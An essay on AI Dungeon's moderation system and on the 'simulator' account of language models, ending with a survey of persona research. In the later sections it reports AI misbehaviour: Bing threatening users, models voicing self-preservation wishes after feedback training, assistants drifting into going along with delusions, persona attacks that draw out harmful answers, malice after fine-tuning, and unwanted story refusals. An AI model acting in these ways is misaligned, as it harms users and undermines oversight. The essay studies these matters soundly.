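In 2022 Latitude announced what it calls the Walls Approach. The name suggests the walls in a video game level, which block players without punishing them for trying to pass. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the company does not moderate unpublished single-player stories, and nothing that happens in them can lead to a flag, suspension or ban. The limits apply to the model's output, which must not promote or glorify the sexual exploitation of children.

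The game generates several possible replies to each input, and if the filter rejects one, the player gets another. If none passes, the player sees an explanation and some suggestions for continuing the story. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and three replies, the filter would wrongly reject all three only once in a million turns if its errors were independent. But all three replies continue the same scene, so the errors would often occur together and the real rate would be higher.

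This reduces the harm done by errors more than their number. The filter in the invented case could make all of its 9,990 mistakes under the new system, and most players would receive a different paragraph without noticing. The model's own violations also become easier to deal with, because the program discards the passage without having to decide who was to blame. But a player who deliberately seeks forbidden material in private faces no penalty, and the filter becomes the only safeguard, so nobody at Latitude will find out when it misses something.

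Latitude now encrypts stored stories. This would make a stolen copy of the database less useful, but the game still has to decrypt the relevant text before the model can continue it. Another company, Hive, scores the model's output for safety. According to Latitude, Hive deletes the text immediately afterward and does not use it for training. Players can choose among three safety settings, which Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* compares to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R.

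Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* answers no, except when players give permission for technical support or submit feedback that includes their prompt. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes another exception. If the filter for sexual content involving minors stops a story by mistake, the player can press a button to continue, and the game then sends the story for anonymous review. This is much better than the system of April 2021, because the player starts the process and risks no ban. But players can't use the button to continue without also submitting the story.

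Published stories have far stricter rules. Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, in force in 2026, divide them into Everyone, Teen, Mature and Unrated. Defeating a dragon is suitable for Everyone, and graphic torture belongs in Unrated. Some material cannot be published at any rating, including sexual content involving real or fictional minors, incest and sexual violence. A note saying that all the characters are adults does not exempt a story that suggests otherwise. An AI suggests the rating, and a creator who disagrees can ask for human review.

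Latitude's penalties usually affect only publishing. It can remove a comment, change a rating or stop someone from publishing, and it reserves a complete ban for especially serious or repeated violations. Responsibility is much easier to assign here than in a private adventure because the rules apply to text that a player chose to publish, whoever wrote the first draft. The *Voyage Community Guidelines*, for Latitude's newer game, base a world's rating on its overall tone and not on isolated moments, but they keep an absolute ban on unpublishable content.

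In recent years, some models have also interrupted players' stories with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue". Latitude says that its own filter does not produce these refusals, and calls them hallucinations caused by censored training data. "Hallucination" is an odd word for them, because the apology sounds like the assistant that the model's developers trained it to be, rather than a character in the story.

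## From the game to a general account of language models

An assistant's apology is jarring in AI Dungeon because players expect the model to speak as whichever character the story needs. Between 2021 and 2023, a few heavy users of GPT-3 turned that expectation into a general description of language models, now called the simulator account. On this view, a base model is best described as producing characters rather than being one.

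Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published two papers on the subject in 2021. An essayist who writes as janus published *Language models are multiverse generators* the same year and *Simulators* in 2022. In 2023 Reynolds and McDonell restated the idea for academic readers with Murray Shanahan of DeepMind and Imperial College London. These works come from one small circle, so their agreement is weak evidence for the account. One of the 2021 papers came with a writing tool called Loom, which janus developed, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, written by a former housemate for a collection of janus's essays.

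### Anyone who might have written this

In the 2021 essay, janus compares a language model to the laws of physics in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. The LessWrong post *Link to Language models are multiverse generators* calls the comparison an analogy and playful metaphysics. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) also call language models multiverse generators, and think the description fits human imagination too.

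The comparison vividly describes sampling, in which each token drawn determines which branch the text follows. If just two tokens were plausible at each step, a 20-token sentence could come out in more than a million ways. One reader made the seemingly correct objection that branching alone reveals little about language models, since a chess program also deals in branching futures. The branches of a story are unusual because they can differ in who is speaking and what that speaker knows.

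This point is central to the other 2021 paper, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argue that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways *any* person could continue a prompt, while its users tend to imagine one person continuing it. If the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the model often adds a second French sentence, because many documents would continue that way. A good prompt therefore has to make the unwanted continuations improbable as well as allow the wanted one.

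They tested this with French-to-English translation on two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. The scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Names of the two languages with colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
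| "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

A prompt announcing a masterful translator raised Curie's score by 14 points without showing it any translations. This supports the paper's main claim, that examples in a prompt mostly help the model find a skill it already has. It is weaker evidence that the character made the difference, because the prompt with plain colons did just as well on Curie. Both prompts make it obvious that English comes next, which may account for most of the benefit. The experiment also covered only one pair of languages, and OpenAI's published result with 64 examples, 38.3 for a model of about Curie's size, was better than any of these scores.

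For tasks that are hard to specify, Reynolds and McDonell recommend invoking a person in the prompt. Addressing a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand, for example, conveys values and assumptions that would take paragraphs to describe. This method produces a speaker who fits the text, but that may not be the speaker the user needs. In one of their templates, a machine called the Expert Generator summons whoever is best qualified to answer a question. When the question was how to make sure that advanced AI is aligned, GPT-3 continued the text by having the machine summon Elon Musk, which surprised the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

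### The process and its characters

janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains that people who worried about future AI had spent the previous decade comparing a few imagined designs. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. janus argued that GPT was none of these, and that anyone who samples text from it is running a simulation in which a written situation develops over time.

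janus calls the model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. The simulator resembles the laws of physics, and a simulacrum resembles a person who lives under them. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't learned the material, although the student's pen moved in accordance with them. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer from one character in GPT-3's text doesn't show what another character could have answered.

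The guard speaking from behind the library door in the Dragon story is a good example. It wanted to keep strangers away from the books, and it refused to let the wizard in to get one until he had won a game of chess. GPT-3 wrote the guard, but like GPT-2 with Bram the ferryman, it would have moved on to another character as soon as the story did. The guard's aim was part of the text. The model's parameters did not change during the scene, and nothing in training gave the model a reason to care who got the book.

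*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as more like an improviser who has not yet settled on a part than an actor in a scripted play, who knows the part beforehand. The paper accepts the picture of an actor behind a character such as the guard as a first approximation. In its more exact description, the model maintains a "superposition" of simulacra, meaning a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far.

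Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions and then gives up. A human opponent would have had an object in mind all along, but the chatbot, unless it has written one down somewhere, only has to produce a name that fits its earlier answers. Suppose a teapot and a kettle both fit, and the model gives each a probability of one half. If the person re-rolls the last reply ten times, the chance of getting the same object every time is 1 in 512. The paper reports no counts, but anyone who can re-roll a chatbot's replies can run the test.

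They also use re-rolling to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model that is making something up should give a different answer each time. One that is playing an honest speaker with outdated information should keep giving the same wrong answer, as when a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. A deceptive character may be just as consistent, so they suggest changing who the model is talking to. A crooked car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who doesn't know it, and about its mileage to a buyer who doesn't know that. One person can catch him by playing both buyers. The method identifies the kind of character the model is playing, but it can't reveal what the model computed and left out, which was the difficulty with John's parentheses.

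### Tools, agents and characters with aims

The distinction mattered to people concerned with AI safety because the two usual categories, tool and agent, suggest different dangers. They would worry mainly about a tool's users, but with an agent they would also worry about its goals and whether it would resist being switched off. Under the simulator account, a model could have no goals of its own and still write a character with strong ones.

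janus's argument for the first half of that claim concerns training. During its original training, GPT predicted each token of a text that somebody else had already written. Its own guesses never became part of the next prompt, so it could gain nothing by steering a text towards something easier to predict. An agent that wanted to predict well might try to do that, or try to avoid being shut down so that it could go on predicting. GPT's training never rewarded either. janus also proposed what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can portray characters with any goals, pursuing them well or badly. The library guard and a thief who wants to rob him need no change to the model.

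That is only partly reassuring. The guard acts only within a story, but if a wrapper connects the model to an email account or a bank, a character's words can become real actions. Shanahan and colleagues observe that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the swindler was a role. They also point out that the training data is full of stories in which an AI turns on people to save itself. A model without a survival instinct may therefore write such an AI convincingly when a conversation resembles one of those stories. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already threatened users in February 2023. The danger depends on which character the conversation leads the model to play and what the surrounding software lets it do.

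The main objection is that "simulator" suggests a mechanism nobody has found. To predict text well, a model has to do much that doesn't look like imitating a writer, such as recalling facts from more fields than any one person knows. It may solve many problems directly and then phrase the answers in a character's voice. Defenders reply that the account describes the text, not the machinery. The story develops one token at a time, and the model supplies the rule by which it develops, however it computes that rule. This reply answers the objection but reduces the account to a rule of thumb for base models, which is to ask what sort of document the prompt probably came from and how that document would continue. The rule works well for dialogue but badly for anything the model can't do, since a prompt from a brilliant mathematician's notebook won't make GPT-3 factor a huge number. Some readers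 drew broader conclusions from the essay, including that such models could never outperform the people they imitate. The argument about training doesn't support that prediction, and later models have refuted it.

### The game's part in the theory

*Prompt Programming* has the best-documented link to AI Dungeon. Reynolds and McDonell write that users of the game and of OpenAI's service had worked out most of the successful techniques and shared them on blogs and social media. They cite Robertson's list sums and the experiments of KaryoKleptid, who got GPT-3 to work through mathematics step by step in the game. They present their paper as a synthesis and extension of such work. But they generated their sample prompts through OpenAI's service, and thank the company for access.

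AI Dungeon's limits also influenced Loom. A blog post about the tool, which *Multiverse Writing* quotes, praises the game's pinned memory, World Info and automatic summaries, but criticizes it for saving only one version of events per adventure. A player could copy the adventure to try another path, but the game didn't record where the copies diverged, and after a few copies the player would lose track. Loom keeps the branches and lets the writer move between them. This doesn't establish that the game also suggested the multiverse idea, which the *Preface* names as one of the inspirations for Loom.

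The evidence that AI Dungeon influenced *Simulators* is second-hand. According to the *Preface*, an old school friend introduced janus to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and janus used it for hundreds of hours, first through AI Dungeon and later directly. The housemate heard this about three years later. The essay doesn't mention the game. janus writes that the word "simulator" came naturally after hours of playing with GPT, but this could equally mean AI Dungeon or Loom. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* doesn't mention AI Dungeon either, so any influence from the game came through the earlier writings it cites.

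People could also have reached the idea without AI Dungeon. Some had direct access to OpenAI's service, and others used Project December, a program by the game designer Jason Rohrer that ran on the same two generations of models and that Mitchell compares with AI Dungeon. Soon after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that it looked less like an agent than like a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents. There is no documented link between his remark and the game. AI Dungeon made the observation easy for many people, and at least some of those who turned it into a theory had played the game or learned from people who had.

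### One character by training

By the time Shanahan and his co-authors were writing, most newcomers encountered language models through ChatGPT or Bing. The *Preface* says that the training behind such assistants, which gives them a steady default character, challenged some of janus's older ideas. Shanahan's team limited their argument to base models and warned that further training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. They also cited a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a wish to preserve themselves.

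One way to think about the change is as a shift in weight between characters in the mixture. Suppose training makes the assistant 10,000 times as probable as a thief before the conversation starts, and each of the user's messages is 50 times as likely in a story about the thief as in one about the assistant. The thief's weight is then 0.5% after one message, 20% after two, and 93% after three. The numbers are invented and real messages are not independent, but the example shows how a character can barely change after one message and still be replaced over a long conversation.

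Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this inside three openly available assistants, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, recorded its activations (the numbers inside it as it writes) and averaged them for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant, which gave a direction they called the assistant axis. Roles such as consultant and analyst lie near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie far from it. A similar direction already existed in the base models, where it favoured helpful human professions. So the assistant seems to have developed from characters the model had learned before it was trained as an assistant.

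The researchers next used other language models to play users in long conversations. The assistants stayed near their end of the axis in conversations about code, but drifted away when a user was emotionally vulnerable, as in therapy, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to go along with a user's delusions or give harmful answers.

To limit the drift, the researchers set a floor. If h is the list of activations, v the axis as a direction of length one and m the lowest permitted position, then whenever h · v falls below m the program replaces h with

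h + (m − h · v) v

If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, for example, the method adds 2v, which moves the model back to 5 without changing any other direction. In 1,100 attempts to get harmful answers by giving the model a persona, this roughly halved the number of harmful answers, while scores on ability tests barely changed. The reduction is good evidence that the position on the axis causes some of the behaviour. But about half of the harmful answers remained, so one direction doesn't capture everything about the character.

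Training can also change the default character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied malice, flattery and the invention of facts in two assistants of seven and eight billion parameters. For each trait, they compared the activations behind answers that showed it with those behind answers that didn't, and took the difference as the trait's direction. They then fine-tuned the models on different sets of text. The further a model had moved along a trait's direction, the more strongly it showed the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Some of the text contained nothing malicious, yet training on faulty solutions to mathematics problems made a model more malicious in unrelated conversations. Latitude's players had seen something milder when training on 93 amateur stories brought Count Grey into their adventures, but they could write him out again,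 whereas a shift in the assistant's own character affects users who never asked for a character.

Deliberate training can also make a character hard to dislodge. For *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small open models eleven different personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They wrote a list of first-person principles for each persona, trained the model to prefer answers that followed them, and then trained it further on its own reflections and conversations in character. When they told the models to stop playing a role, the trained personas persisted better than personas created only by a prompt or by adjusting activations. In AI Dungeon, by contrast, a single typed sentence could replace the speaker. The method also worked for the malevolent persona, so a persona's stability does not guarantee that its character is good.

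Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic combine many such findings in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns a large cast of characters from its original training, and that later training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. This keeps most of the simulator account but lets the developer partly choose the character. It would explain why training a model on faulty mathematics can make it malicious, since a person who knowingly gives wrong answers is probably untrustworthy in other ways. They leave open whether the rest of the model is neutral machinery, like an operating system running a program, or has aims of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. The experiments on drift can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measure how far a model has moved from its usual character, which could happen in either case.
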